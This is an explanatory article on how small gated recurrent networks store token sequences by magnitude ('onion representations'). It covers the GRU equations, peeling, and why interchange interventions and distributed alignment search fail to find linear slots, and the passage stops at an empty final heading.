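# Onion representations: how small gated recurrent networks store token sequences by magnitude

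## What were the networks trained to do, and how was their memory expected to work?

A neural network that uses an onion representation stores a whole sequence in one vector. Each token (one symbol from a fixed list) has the same direction at every position, and its magnitude marks the position. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) reported onion representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat strings of random tokens. The largest networks trained on the same task kept each position in a separate part of the vector.

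The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a network computes from the numbers inside it. Most methods in the field look for information along directions in those numbers, on the assumption that networks store it linearly. Csordás and colleagues presented their paper at the BlackboxNLP workshop in Miami in November 2024. They offered the small networks as a counterexample to the strongest version of that assumption, though whether the networks qualify depends on what "linear" means.

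### The gated recurrent unit

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time. From each step to the next it carries a vector, the hidden state, and it computes the new state from the old one and the item it has just read:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector that stands for the token at step $t$. The hidden state has $N$ entries, or channels, where $N$ is the hidden size. These $N$ numbers are a recurrent network's only record of earlier tokens, whereas a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can access earlier tokens through its attention mechanism.

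In the simplest kind of recurrent network, $f$ computes every channel afresh at each step, which makes it hard to keep anything for long. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a cell with gates that let each channel hold on to part of its old value. This is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, and its standard form is:

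$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$u_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors channel by channel.

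The third line computes the candidate $u_t$, the proposed new content. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into that computation. Where it is near 0, the candidate is computed as if the current token were the first in the sequence. The last line mixes the old state with the candidate, and the update gate $z_t$ sets the proportions. Suppose a channel holds 0.8, the candidate is −0.4 and the update gate is 0.25. The channel's new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. The channel would have stayed at 0.8 if the update gate were 0, and changed to −0.4 if it were 1.

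Csordás and colleagues print $h_t$ where the equations above have $h_{t-1}$, in both gates and the candidate. This is almost certainly a slip, because it would make the new state depend on itself. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) and *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) both use $h_{t-1}$. Cho and colleagues multiply the old state by $z$, so a gate near 1 keeps the old state in their paper but overwrites it in the later ones.

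Applying the last equation repeatedly from $h_0 = 0$ gives the state after $L$ tokens as a weighted sum of all the candidates:

$$h_L = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \Big( z_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{L} (1 - z_k) \Big) \odot u_j$$

The weight on step $j$ depends on how far the update gate opened at that step and at every later one. The update gates therefore have a lot of control over what remains in the final state, and at what strength. The final state is not quite a sum of one vector per token, because each candidate also depends on the state before it.

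Csordás and colleagues chose the GRU over the better-known long short-term memory cell (LSTM) because a GRU carries one vector from step to step instead of two, so experimenters have only one place to alter the memory. They also had in mind structured state-space models, a newer family of recurrent designs that compete with transformers.

### The repeat task

The network reads a string of random tokens, then a marker that signals when to start repeating, and must output the same tokens in the same order. For example, after b, d, a, c and the marker, the correct output is b, d, a, c. Csordás and colleagues drew each token from 30 symbols, with repeats allowed, and chose the length of each string at random from 1 to 9. Because the tokens are random, none can be predicted from its neighbours, so the network has to store the identity and position of every one.

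The training set contained a million generated strings and the test set another 5,000, with no string in both. There are about 20 trillion possible strings of length 9, so memorising the training set would help little on the test. A million random draws would almost certainly include all 30 strings of length 1 and all 900 of length 2, so the test strings must have at least three tokens, and most must have more.

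A single network, with one set of weights, both reads the string and repeats it. Its outputs during the reading phase are not used in training. The translation system of Cho and colleagues used one network to compress the source phrase into a summary vector and a second network, which received that vector at every step, to write the translation. In the repeat task, the network has no separate copy of a summary to consult. The state $h_L$, after the last token of the string, is the only route from input to output, and every later step may overwrite part of it.

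A string of nine tokens from 30 symbols carries about 44 bits of information (9 × log₂ 30). The signs of 48 numbers could in principle record that much, so even the smallest network in the study had enough capacity. But it had to arrange the information so that the gates could write it and the output layer could read it back in order.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks with hidden sizes of N = 48, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, with five runs at each size. The six square matrices in the GRU equations hold about 14,000 weights at the smallest size and 6.3 million at the largest. Training used AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, and ran for up to 40,000 steps on batches of 256 strings, or roughly ten passes through the data.

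### Two ways of decoding, and how well each worked

At each step of the repeat phase a linear layer turns the state into a probability for every symbol:

$$y_t = \mathrm{softmax}(h_t W_o + b_o)$$

This layer is the same at every step, so the state has to change for the output to move from the first token to the second. The study used two versions of the network, which differed in what could drive that change.

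In the main version, the network receives each token it outputs as its next input. This output feedback, also called autoregressive decoding, is the usual way of generating text. In the comparison version, the network receives the same padding token at every step of the repeat phase, so it must advance through the string using only its state.

The measure of success was exact-match accuracy, which counts a string as correct only if every token in it is correct. Csordás and colleagues report these means over five runs, with standard deviations:

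| Decoding | N = 48 | N = 64 | N = 128 | N = 256 | N = 512 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output feedback | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Padding tokens only | 0.88 ± 0.11 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

With feedback, even the smallest network repeats 19 out of 20 strings without error, so its accuracy per token must be higher still. The small networks clearly hold most strings in full and in order, and any account of their memory has to explain how they do this.

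The only weak result is for the smallest network with padding only, where scores also vary widely between runs. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to crowding, because the network has to distinguish every combination of symbol and position in a space of 48 dimensions. They count 300 directions, though 30 × 9 is 270. Crowding may well be part of the explanation. But 270 directions are also far too many to be at right angles to each other in 64 dimensions, and at that size the padding-only networks scored 1.00, slightly better than the networks with feedback. So having more directions than dimensions doesn't by itself prevent a high score, and some other effect of small size must also contribute.

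### Directions, subspaces and the first guess

A hidden state of $N$ numbers is a point in $N$-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, with a direction and a length. In interpretability research, a "feature" is a piece of information that a network encodes, such as "the third token is d". In the simplest case, a feature corresponds to a single direction, which need not line up with any one channel. Moving the state along that direction changes the feature.

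A linear subspace is a set of directions that a linear projection can isolate. The projection keeps the part of the state that lies along those directions and discards the rest. In three-dimensional space, for example, the floor is a two-dimensional subspace and the vertical is a one-dimensional subspace, so an object can rise without changing its position relative to the floor plan. Similarly, when two features lie in separate subspaces, an experimenter can alter one without changing the other.

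One reason to expect networks to store features as directions is that a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. As *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out, this lets the neuron pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, which it could not do for a feature in another format. The paper also distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that changing the state along a direction changes the model's behaviour, so establishing it requires an intervention. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe, a simple separate model trained on the states, can read the feature out.

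The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) states the weak form as a claim about "some or many" of the features that networks use. The strong form, as Csordás and colleagues take it from him, extends the claim to all concepts. Successful examples support the weak form but cannot establish the strong one, however many there are. A single genuine exception would refute only the strong form. Some versions of the hypothesis also require each feature to be one-dimensional, but Csordás and colleagues drop this requirement and count a subspace of several dimensions as linear.

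The task has up to nine variables, one per position, and each takes one of 30 values, so the first hypothesis was that the memory has nine slots. Each position $k$ would have its own linear subspace $S_k$ of the hidden state space, and the token at that position would determine the state's component in $S_k$. The same token would then have a different direction at each position. Replacing the contents of $S_3$ would change only the third token of the output.

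The slots could differ in size. Every string has a first token, but if all lengths are equally likely, only one string in nine has a ninth, so Csordás and colleagues reasoned that training might reserve more dimensions for the early positions. Some dimensions might also lie outside all the slots and store other information, such as the length of the string.

A GRU is well suited to this kind of memory. If the update gates of one group of channels open at step 3 and stay shut afterwards, those channels still hold the content of step 3 when the string ends. The gates depend only on the current token and the previous state, so the state would also need a small addition, some record of how many tokens have passed.

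The scheme could in principle fit even in a small hidden state. Dividing 48 dimensions among nine positions leaves about five for each. A linear layer can tell 30 tokens apart in five dimensions, or even in two, as long as their vectors have the same length and point in different directions, because each vector then scores highest against itself. But as the vectors get closer together, smaller errors in the state are enough to turn one token into another. The gates also allow an arrangement that needs fewer dimensions, in which all positions share the same channels at different strengths, and the smallest networks used this one.

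## How can one vector hold a sequence in layers of different magnitude?

A written number uses the same ten digits in every place, and a digit's place determines its value. In 0.353, the first 3 is worth a hundred times as much as the last. Similarly, a network with an onion representation multiplies each token's vector by a positional scale, a factor that depends on the token's place in the string. The memory is the sum of these scaled vectors, each of which is one layer of the onion.

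A recurrent network needs some arrangement like this because, as *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) points out, it has to encode identity and position together in a single state.

### A toy model with fixed scales

To show the principle on its own, Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with no gates. Its memory is a vector $h$, and a separate number $s$ holds the current scale. At each step the model multiplies the incoming token's vector by the scale and adds the result to the memory:

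$$h_t = h_{t-1} + s_t x_t$$

The model adds the first token at a scale of 1. The scale is then multiplied by γ = 0.4 at each step, so the second token is added at 0.4, the third at 0.16 and the fourth at 0.064. When the repeat phase starts, the scale jumps to −1 and is again multiplied by γ at each step. The model therefore subtracts each token it outputs at the same scale it used to add that token.

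The output layer gives every token a score, and the model outputs the token with the highest one. If the first layer of the memory is large enough compared with the others, the first token scores highest, even though the memory is a mixture of all the tokens. Output feedback then returns that token as the next input. This input is the token's exact vector, so subtracting it removes the whole layer and nothing else. The second layer is now the largest, and the cycle, called peeling, repeats.

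Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and the sequence of scales by hand and trained only the token vectors and the output layer. All five runs reached perfect validation accuracy. The result shows that peeling can solve the task and that training can find suitable vectors, but not that a GRU would arrive at such a sequence of scales by itself.

The published equations need a small repair. In them the scale switches to −1 at step $L+1$, straight after the last token of the string. That works if the first output comes back as input at that very step. In the repeat task, however, step $L+1$ belongs to the marker that starts the repeat phase. The model would then subtract the marker's vector at full strength and the first token at only 0.4, leaving 60 per cent of the first layer in place. The following sequence of scales avoids this:

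$$s_t = \begin{cases} \gamma^{t-1} & 1 \le t \le L \\ 0 & t = L+1 \\ -\gamma^{t-L-2} & t \ge L+2 \end{cases}$$

Here the marker leaves the memory unchanged. The model outputs the first token after step $L+1$, receives it back at step $L+2$ and subtracts it at full strength. Since the toy model scored perfectly, the published version probably just omits the marker.

### Peeling the string b, a, b, c

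Suppose that the vectors for a, b and c all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that the amount of each token in the memory is a separate number. With γ = 0.4, the string b, a, b, c puts 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 of b into the memory, 0.4 of a and 0.064 of c. The two b's lie along the same direction and merge into one number. The model then reads the string back as follows:

| Amount of a | Amount of b | Amount of c | Output | Amount to subtract |
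|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 0.064 | b | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 | a | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.064 | b | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.064 | c | 0.064 |

The first subtraction removes 1 from b's total of 1.16, and the remaining 0.16 is the b from the third position. So the model can handle a repeated token as long as it subtracts at the right scale, which requires keeping count of the tokens it has already output.

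Thirty token vectors can all be perpendicular to one another in 48 dimensions, so even the smallest networks in the study had enough dimensions for this arrangement.

Peeling recovers the layers only in order. To reach the b in the third position, the model first has to remove the b and the a before it. Csordás and colleagues accept this as a limit of the code, which suits reading a sequence forwards or backwards but not looking up an arbitrary position. For backwards reading, the scales would have to grow from one token to the next instead of shrinking.

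An older method adds up a whole sequence in one vector and can still look up any position directly. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) describes recurrent networks that multiply the whole memory by a fixed matrix $W$ at every step before adding the next token's vector. A token added $K$ steps ago has therefore been multiplied by $W$ $K$ times. Multiplying the memory by $W^{-K}$ returns that token's vector to its original direction, and comparing the result with the list of token vectors identifies the token. If $W$ only rotates vectors, their lengths don't change, so all the tokens stay equally strong and position is encoded only in direction.

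This direct access requires large vectors, because the other tokens remain in the memory as noise. The paper's example uses random vectors with 10,000 entries for an alphabet of 27 symbols. Two random vectors of length 1 with $N$ entries typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so at that size eight other tokens add noise of about 0.03 to a signal of 1. With 48 entries the noise would be about 0.4, and any of 29 wrong tokens could score higher than the correct one by chance. Trained vectors could do better than random ones, but the comparison suggests why peeling helps a small network, which then never has to pick out a token from among others of equal strength.

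### Why the ratio has to stay below one half

Peeling fails if the later layers can add up to more than the current one. Suppose the model has correctly removed the first $k-1$ layers. The memory then contains at least $\gamma^{k-1}$ of the correct token. In the worst case, every later position holds the same wrong token, and their layers all point the same way. Together they amount to

$$\gamma^{k} + \gamma^{k+1} + \dots + \gamma^{L-1} = \gamma^{k-1} \cdot \frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma^{L-k})}{1-\gamma} < \gamma^{k-1} \cdot \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

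The fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ equals 1 when γ is one half. When γ is smaller, the correct token scores highest whatever follows it, which is why Csordás and colleagues chose a value under 0.5. At γ = 0.4 the fraction is two thirds, so the correct token leads by at least a third of its own layer's magnitude. For strings of up to nine tokens, the exact limit on γ is slightly higher, at about 0.501.

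One misreading causes later ones because the model subtracts the wrong vector. For example, at γ = 0.6, the memory for the string a, b, b, b contains 1 of a and 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176 of b, so the model outputs b first. It then subtracts 1 from b, although the largest b layer was only 0.6. That leaves 1 of a and 0.176 of b, and the next two outputs are both a. The model returns b, a, a, b, with three of the four tokens wrong.

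In this case the information is still in the memory, and a cleverer way of reading could recover it. At γ ≈ 0.618, some strings are impossible to recover because they produce the same vector as another string. For example, since $\gamma + \gamma^2 = 1$, the strings a, b, b and b, a, a both produce exactly 1 of a and 1 of b.

A network trained on random strings could use a ratio γ somewhat above the worst-case bound of one half and still score well on the repeat task. At γ = 0.6, two copies of a wrong token cannot outweigh the correct one, since they add up to at most 0.96 of its layer. An error requires at least three copies, most of them soon after the correct token. With 30 symbols, by a rough count, that happens in only about one in fifty strings of length 9. At γ = 0.7, two copies can be enough, and about a third of such strings would fail.

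### How a GRU can produce shrinking scales

A GRU has no separate number for the scale. Its update gates have to do that work, through the weight that they give to the candidate from each step $j$ in the final state:

$$w_j = z_j \prod_{t=j+1}^{L} (1 - z_t)$$

Three sequences of gate values for a string of four tokens show how much depends on their timing:

| Update gates | Weights in the final state | Order in which peeling returns the tokens |
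|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.063, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | Backwards |
| 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | None, as all layers are equal |
| 1, 0.286, 0.103, 0.039 | 0.616, 0.246, 0.099, 0.039 | Forwards |

With constant gates, the memory is leaky and the latest token is always the strongest, but the repeat task needs the first token to be the strongest. Gates of $1/j$ compute a running average, which records which tokens occurred but not their order. To make the first token the strongest, the gates have to close faster than $1/j$.

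How much faster follows from dividing one weight by the one before it. The ratio $w_{j+1}/w_j$ is equal to γ when

$$\frac{z_{j+1}}{1-z_{j+1}} = \gamma z_j$$

If the gate starts fully open, γ = 0.4 gives the values in the last row of the table. The weights are smaller than in the toy model because they must add up to 1, but each is still 0.4 times the one before. By the ninth token, the gate must have fallen to about 0.0004.

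The sigmoid function makes this sequence easy for a network to produce. If $z = \sigma(p)$, then $z/(1-z) = e^{p}$, so the condition becomes $p_{j+1} = \ln\gamma + \ln z_j$. Once the gate is small, $\ln z_j$ is almost the same as $p_j$, so the gate's input $p$ only has to fall by a constant 0.92 at each step. A part of the state that counts steps at an even pace would therefore be enough to shrink the scale geometrically, and the same count could drive every channel at once.

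This account is idealised because it treats each candidate as a fixed vector for its token, which is accurate only where the reset gate is near 0 and shuts out the old state. The update gate may also depend on the token, which would give some tokens larger layers than others at the same position. And each channel has its own gate. If some channels shrink by 0.4 per step and others by 0.5, a token's vector changes direction slightly as it gets smaller, so a real GRU can only approximate the pure onion code.

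Peeling is harder to derive from the equations than writing is. In the toy model, the scale changes sign when the repeat phase starts. An update gate's value is always between 0 and 1, so the candidate would have to change sign instead. The token d would then add a vector to the state while the network reads the string and subtract the same vector while it repeats the string. The input weights alone can't cause this, because with the state and the reset gate held constant, tanh turns a larger input into a larger candidate in both phases. The change of sign must therefore come from the old state, through the reset gate, or the network must remove the token another way, for instance by opening the update gate in the channels where that token is strong.

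Csordás and colleagues say the network can peel using the token it receives back. They infer that it does so from its behavior under intervention and from attempts to read its state with and without feedback. They do not trace this step through the weights of a trained GRU.

### What the gates of a small network do

Csordás and colleagues got the idea of a magnitude code from looking at the update gates. After their first attempts to find separate slots in the small networks failed, they plotted the gate values of a network with N = 64 as it read a string. All its channels closed gradually and at the same time, whereas individual channels in a network with N = 1,024 closed sharply at different positions.

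The gates close gradually and in all channels together, so no channel is reserved for any one position. The network writes every token into all the channels, and only the strength differs from token to token. A memory with slots would need gates that close sharply. The gradual, shared closing also fits the idea that a single count drives all the gates.

But the shape of the curves is weak evidence by itself. Gates of 1, 0.5, 0.333 and 0.25 also close gradually and together, but they produce layers of equal size. To distinguish that case from an onion, one has to know how fast the gates close and multiply their values into a weight for each position. Even then, the weights would show only how much of each candidate survives, not whether the candidates for a token point the same way at every position. Csordás and colleagues used the plot to form a hypothesis, then tested it by editing the state.

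### How small can a layer get?

At γ = 0.4, the ninth layer has a scale of $0.4^8$, or about 0.00066, which is small enough to cause two practical problems.

The output layer has to choose a token based on tiny differences in score. In the example above, the last reading contains 0.064 of c and nothing else. If the output weights are the token vectors themselves and there are 30 symbols, the softmax function gives c a probability of 3.5 per cent and every other token 3.3 per cent. The model still outputs c because it picks the token with the highest score, but training rewards confident predictions. Output weights 100 times larger would raise the probability of c to about 95 per cent. To reach the same probability for a ninth layer, they would have to be about 10,000 times larger. The output layer also adds a fixed bias to each token's score, and any difference between these biases has to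 be smaller than the gap that the last layer produces.

The other problem is rounding, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. The 16-bit format bf16, common in training neural networks, has only eight significant binary digits, so the values it can represent between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. If a channel holds the value 1 and the network adds less than half that step, about 0.0039, the result rounds back to 1. The seventh layer, at 0.0041, would just register, although rounding would almost double it. The eighth, at 0.0016, and the ninth would be lost. With 32-bit numbers, the same channel could register 19 layers.

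Csordás and colleagues nevertheless report that the networks learn onion representations easily even in bf16. They suggest that this may be because many channels hold redundant copies of the same information and act as an ensemble. This is plausible because the steps of a floating-point format get finer as the number gets smaller, so whether a layer registers depends on its size relative to the total in its channel. A token's vector has both positive and negative entries, so the early tokens will largely cancel out in some channels. If the total there is about 0.2, the steps are only about 0.001 wide, and an addition of 0.00066 still registers. The output layer adds up evidence from all the channels, so it can identify a token even when many of them have lost it.

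A higher ratio would also help. At γ = 0.5 the ninth layer is six times as large as at 0.4, and at 0.6 it is about 25 times as large, but with an occasional error on strings with many repeats. The larger layer could be worth those errors for a network that stores nine random tokens in low precision.

The networks with N = 64 can handle long strings. The test set can contain hardly any strings shorter than four tokens, so about one in six test strings has the full nine. The networks get 97 per cent of all test strings right, so even if every error falls on the nine-token strings, they must get at least four out of five of those right. Csordás and colleagues leave open how many more tokens the same state could hold, and their networks never had to store more than nine.

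## Why did swapping linear subspaces fail on the small networks?

To search for slots, Csordás and colleagues tried to move single tokens from the memory of one string into the memory of another. This worked on their largest networks but almost never on those with N = 48 or N = 64.

The search relied on interchange interventions. An experimenter runs a network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copies part of the network's internal state from the source run into the base run. The base run then continues from the altered state. If the copied part encodes a particular piece of information, the output should change as if only that information had changed. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) scores a hypothesis about a network by the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

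### Base, source and target

Csordás and colleagues built each test case backwards from the correct answer. They started with a random target string and gave each position a 50 per cent chance of joining a set $I$, the positions to be swapped. The base is a copy of the target with random tokens at the positions in $I$. The source is a copy with random tokens at all the other positions. In their example the target is b, d, a, c and $I$ contains positions 1 and 3:

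| String | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | b | d | a | c |
| Base | X | d | Y | c |
| Source | b | 4 | a | 1 |

The base matches the target string at positions 2 and 4, and the source matches it at positions 1 and 3. The network processes each string separately, which gives two final hidden states. If the memory has one slot per position, copying slots 1 and 3 from the source state into the base state should make the network output the target, b, d, a, c. The swap succeeds only if every output token matches the target.

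### Looking for slots in a rotated state

The swap requires knowing where the slots are, and they need not line up with the channels of the hidden state. Geiger and colleagues show the difficulty with a tiny network that has two inputs and two hidden units and outputs "true" only if both inputs are 1. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so the two slots lie along rotated axes and each hidden unit holds a mixture of both inputs. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the first hidden unit from the source leaves the output "false", though it would change the output to "true" if that unit held only the first input. If the experimenter rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, makes the swap and then reverses the rotation, the output is "true", as predicted.

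Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds such a rotation by gradient descent. In the original version, the experimenter chooses beforehand how many dimensions each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that manual choice with a mask learned along with the rotation. Csordás and colleagues also learn the number of dimensions, because they expected early positions to take up more of them than late ones.

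In their version, a matrix $R$ rotates the hidden state, and a table $A$ of zeros and ones assigns each rotated dimension to at most one position.

The assignments are all-or-nothing, so gradient descent cannot adjust them directly. The method handles this with the Gumbel-softmax technique. Each rotated dimension has ten learned scores, one for each of the nine positions and one for "none". At every training step, the method adds random noise to the scores and picks the option with the highest total, so that close alternatives also get tried. The swap uses that single option, but the method calculates how to change the scores as if the choice had been a smooth blend of all ten.

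The swap itself has three steps. Let $h^b$ and $h^s$ be the final states for the base and the source, and let $m$ be a mask that is 1 on the dimensions assigned to the positions in $I$ and 0 elsewhere. The method rotates both states, takes the masked dimensions from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back:

$$\hat{h} = R^{\top}\big(m \odot R h^s + (1-m) \odot R h^b\big)$$

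The same operation can also be written as a change to the base state:

$$\hat{h} = h^b + P\,(h^s - h^b), \qquad P = R^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\,R$$

Here $P$ is an orthogonal projection. It keeps the part of the difference between the two states that lies in the chosen slots and discards the part at right angles to them.

The trained GRU then repeats the string from $\hat{h}$. Training compares its output with the target and adjusts only $R$ and the scores behind $A$. The GRU's weights stay frozen, so the method can only find slots that the decoder already uses. At N = 64 the search is fairly small, with 2,016 free angles in the rotation and 640 assignment scores to fit on the original million training strings.

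### The single-token swap

The single-token swap, which the paper calls the unigram intervention, scored 0.00 at both N = 48 and N = 64, averaged over five networks of each size. The same networks repeat nearly all ordinary strings without error, so the decoder works well when it starts from a natural state.

A string counts as correct only if every token is right, so a score of 0.00 means that the method could not assemble a complete memory from two partial ones, even for short strings. Individual tokens could still be right. Even a swap that did nothing would get about half of them right, because the base already agrees with the target at about half the positions. The score is also lower than it should be under the procedure as described. When $I$ is empty, the base is identical to the target and the swap succeeds automatically. That happens one time in 16 for four-token strings, which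 should lift the average above 0.00, so Csordás and colleagues probably left those cases out.

### Pairs of adjacent tokens

Csordás and colleagues' second hypothesis was that the network stores each pair of consecutive tokens in its own linear subspace. The memory of b, d, a, c would then consist of the pairs (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c), which they call bigram variables.

Output feedback makes stored pairs useful to a network. After the network outputs d, it receives d as its next input. It can then compare d with the first member of each stored pair, find (d, a) and output a, without counting how many tokens it has already output.

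This lookup can't be the whole mechanism. In the string b, a, b, c, two pairs begin with b, so the input b does not determine which to use. About three quarters of random nine-token strings contain at least one repeated token, so lookup alone would often leave the next token ambiguous. Csordás and colleagues accept that another mechanism must handle repeats. The network would also need another way to find the first token, since no token of the string comes before it.

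Testing for pairs requires different sources. Except at the ends of the string, each token belongs to two pairs, and the swap has to replace both. To change position 2 of the base b, X, a, c and get the target output b, d, a, c, the swap has to bring in the pairs (b, d) and (d, a). The source must therefore start with b, d, a and can differ from the target only in the fourth position. The test changes one token at a time because changing several would replace most of the memory with that of a source almost identical to the target.

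The pair swap is an easier test than the single-token swap because it changes only one token, and the material it copies may include that token's neighbours, which are already correct. Csordás and colleagues note that a network with a separate slot for each token would pass both tests, because the pair swap replaces everything the single-token swap does and more. Success would therefore not show that the network stores pairs as units, but failure counts against both hypotheses.

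The pair swap scored 0.01 at both N = 48 and N = 64. Even these scores are not evidence that the swap partly worked, because a random token drawn from 30 symbols matches the one it replaces about once in 30 times, and in those cases leaving the base unchanged would give the right answer.

### Why no rotation can separate the layers

If the small networks use an onion code, the failures follow from geometry. Take strings of two tokens, with a scale of 1 for the first position and 0.4 for the second. Let the vectors for a, b and c have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. The base is (a, b), the source is (b, c), and the swap should replace only the second token, giving the target (a, c). The three memories contain these amounts of each token:

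| Memory | Amount of a | Amount of b | Amount of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (a, b) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Source (b, c) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Target (a, c) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

A swap along the token axes takes each number from either the base or the source. The target has 0 of b, but the base has 0.4 and the source has 1, so no choice of axes works. Copying only the c axis leaves 0.4 of b in the memory alongside 0.4 of c, so the network would output a, and then b and c would tie for the second output. Copying both b and c would bring in b, the source's first token, at full strength, and it would tie with a for the first output.

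Rotating the axes before choosing which dimensions to swap does not help. The swap can only add an orthogonal projection of source minus base, which is (−1, 0.6, 0.4), but it needs to add target minus base, which is (0, −0.4, 0.4). The dot product of a vector with its orthogonal projection always equals the projection's squared length. Here the required change has a squared length of 0.32, but its dot product with source minus base is −0.08, so no orthogonal projection can produce it.

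The method must use one assignment of axes to positions for all strings, so an assignment that works for one case can fail for another. With a source of (d, c) in place of (b, c), copying the b and c axes gives exactly the right memory. But if those axes are assigned to position 2, they aren't available when the next test case needs to change b to c at position 1.

The general reason is that a linear map cannot treat a vector differently because it is longer. Suppose that some linear map $M$ isolates the contents of position 2, and write $v_b$ and $v_c$ for the vectors of b and c. If the base and source differ only in that the base has b at position 2 where the source has c, the map has to keep the whole difference:

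$$M\big(0.4\,(v_c - v_b)\big) = 0.4\,(v_c - v_b)$$

If instead they differ in the same way at position 1, the map has to discard the difference:

$$M(v_c - v_b) = 0$$

But because $M$ is linear, the first equation implies that $M(v_c - v_b) = v_c - v_b$, which contradicts the second. The argument works for any two nonzero scales and does not require the slots to be at right angles. The pair swap has the same problem whenever the base and source also differ somewhere outside the three tokens that they must share.

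The proof requires the token's direction to be exactly the same at both positions, but in a real GRU the directions may be only approximately the same. If so, a linear map could in principle separate the two copies, but only by magnifying the small differences between them, which would also magnify any noise in the state. The rotation method could not separate them, because it requires the contents of different slots to be perpendicular, and the two copies are nearly parallel.

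So an onion code predicts scores close to zero. The reverse inference is weaker, because a search for slots can fail for other reasons.

### Was the search too weak for small states?

The small networks may have slots that DAS can't find in so few dimensions. However, DAS has succeeded in even smaller states. Geiger and colleagues trained feed-forward networks to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. DAS located the two intermediate judgements with an accuracy of 1.00 in a layer of 16 units and 0.99 in a layer of 32, taking the best of three runs. A search restricted to groups of individual units reached only 0.60. But those networks had to store only two true-or-false values, whereas the repeat task requires storing up to nine tokens, each with 30 possible values.

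DAS can also find information in the state of a GRU. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained recurrent networks to read a series of demonstration tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. They found that the networks keep a single count, which goes up during the demonstration and down during the response. But the match with a hypothesised algorithm ranged from very high to none, depending on the architecture, the number of dimensions and details of the task.

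A closer control comes from the networks that Csordás and colleagues trained with padding tokens only. These networks have the same sizes and do the same task, but without output feedback they can't peel. The table compares them with the networks that had feedback:

| Decoding | Swap | N = 48 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output feedback | Single token | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Output feedback | Pair | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
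| Padding tokens only | Single token | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.37 ± 0.17 |
| Padding tokens only | Pair | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.06 |

At N = 64, the pair swap succeeds 95 per cent of the time without feedback and 1 per cent of the time with it, although the state size and search method are the same. A lack of dimensions therefore cannot explain the failure at this size. The search is also unlikely to have reached 95 per cent by exploiting accidents in the network. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by running DAS on networks with random weights, and accuracy rose above chance only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

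The single-token swap is less reassuring because, although its average of 0.37 is well above zero, results vary widely across the five networks and the swap fails more often than it works. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the N = 64 networks without feedback store pairs. This is odd, because they expected pairs on the grounds that feedback makes them useful for lookup. A simpler explanation is that the pair swap scores higher because it is the easier test.

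The control is of little use at N = 48. The swaps reached only 0.18 and 0.06 on networks that repeat 88 per cent of strings correctly, so most of the failures can't come from the networks' own mistakes. Either DAS misses slots in a state of this size, or the networks store the string in some form that neither hypothesis describes. In both cases, the scores of 0.00 and 0.01 on the networks with feedback are weak evidence that those networks have no slots. One passage in the paper's appendix describes the pair swap as successful at all sizes, which contradicts both the scores and another passage acknowledging that no intervention works well at N = 48.

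### Slots at an angle

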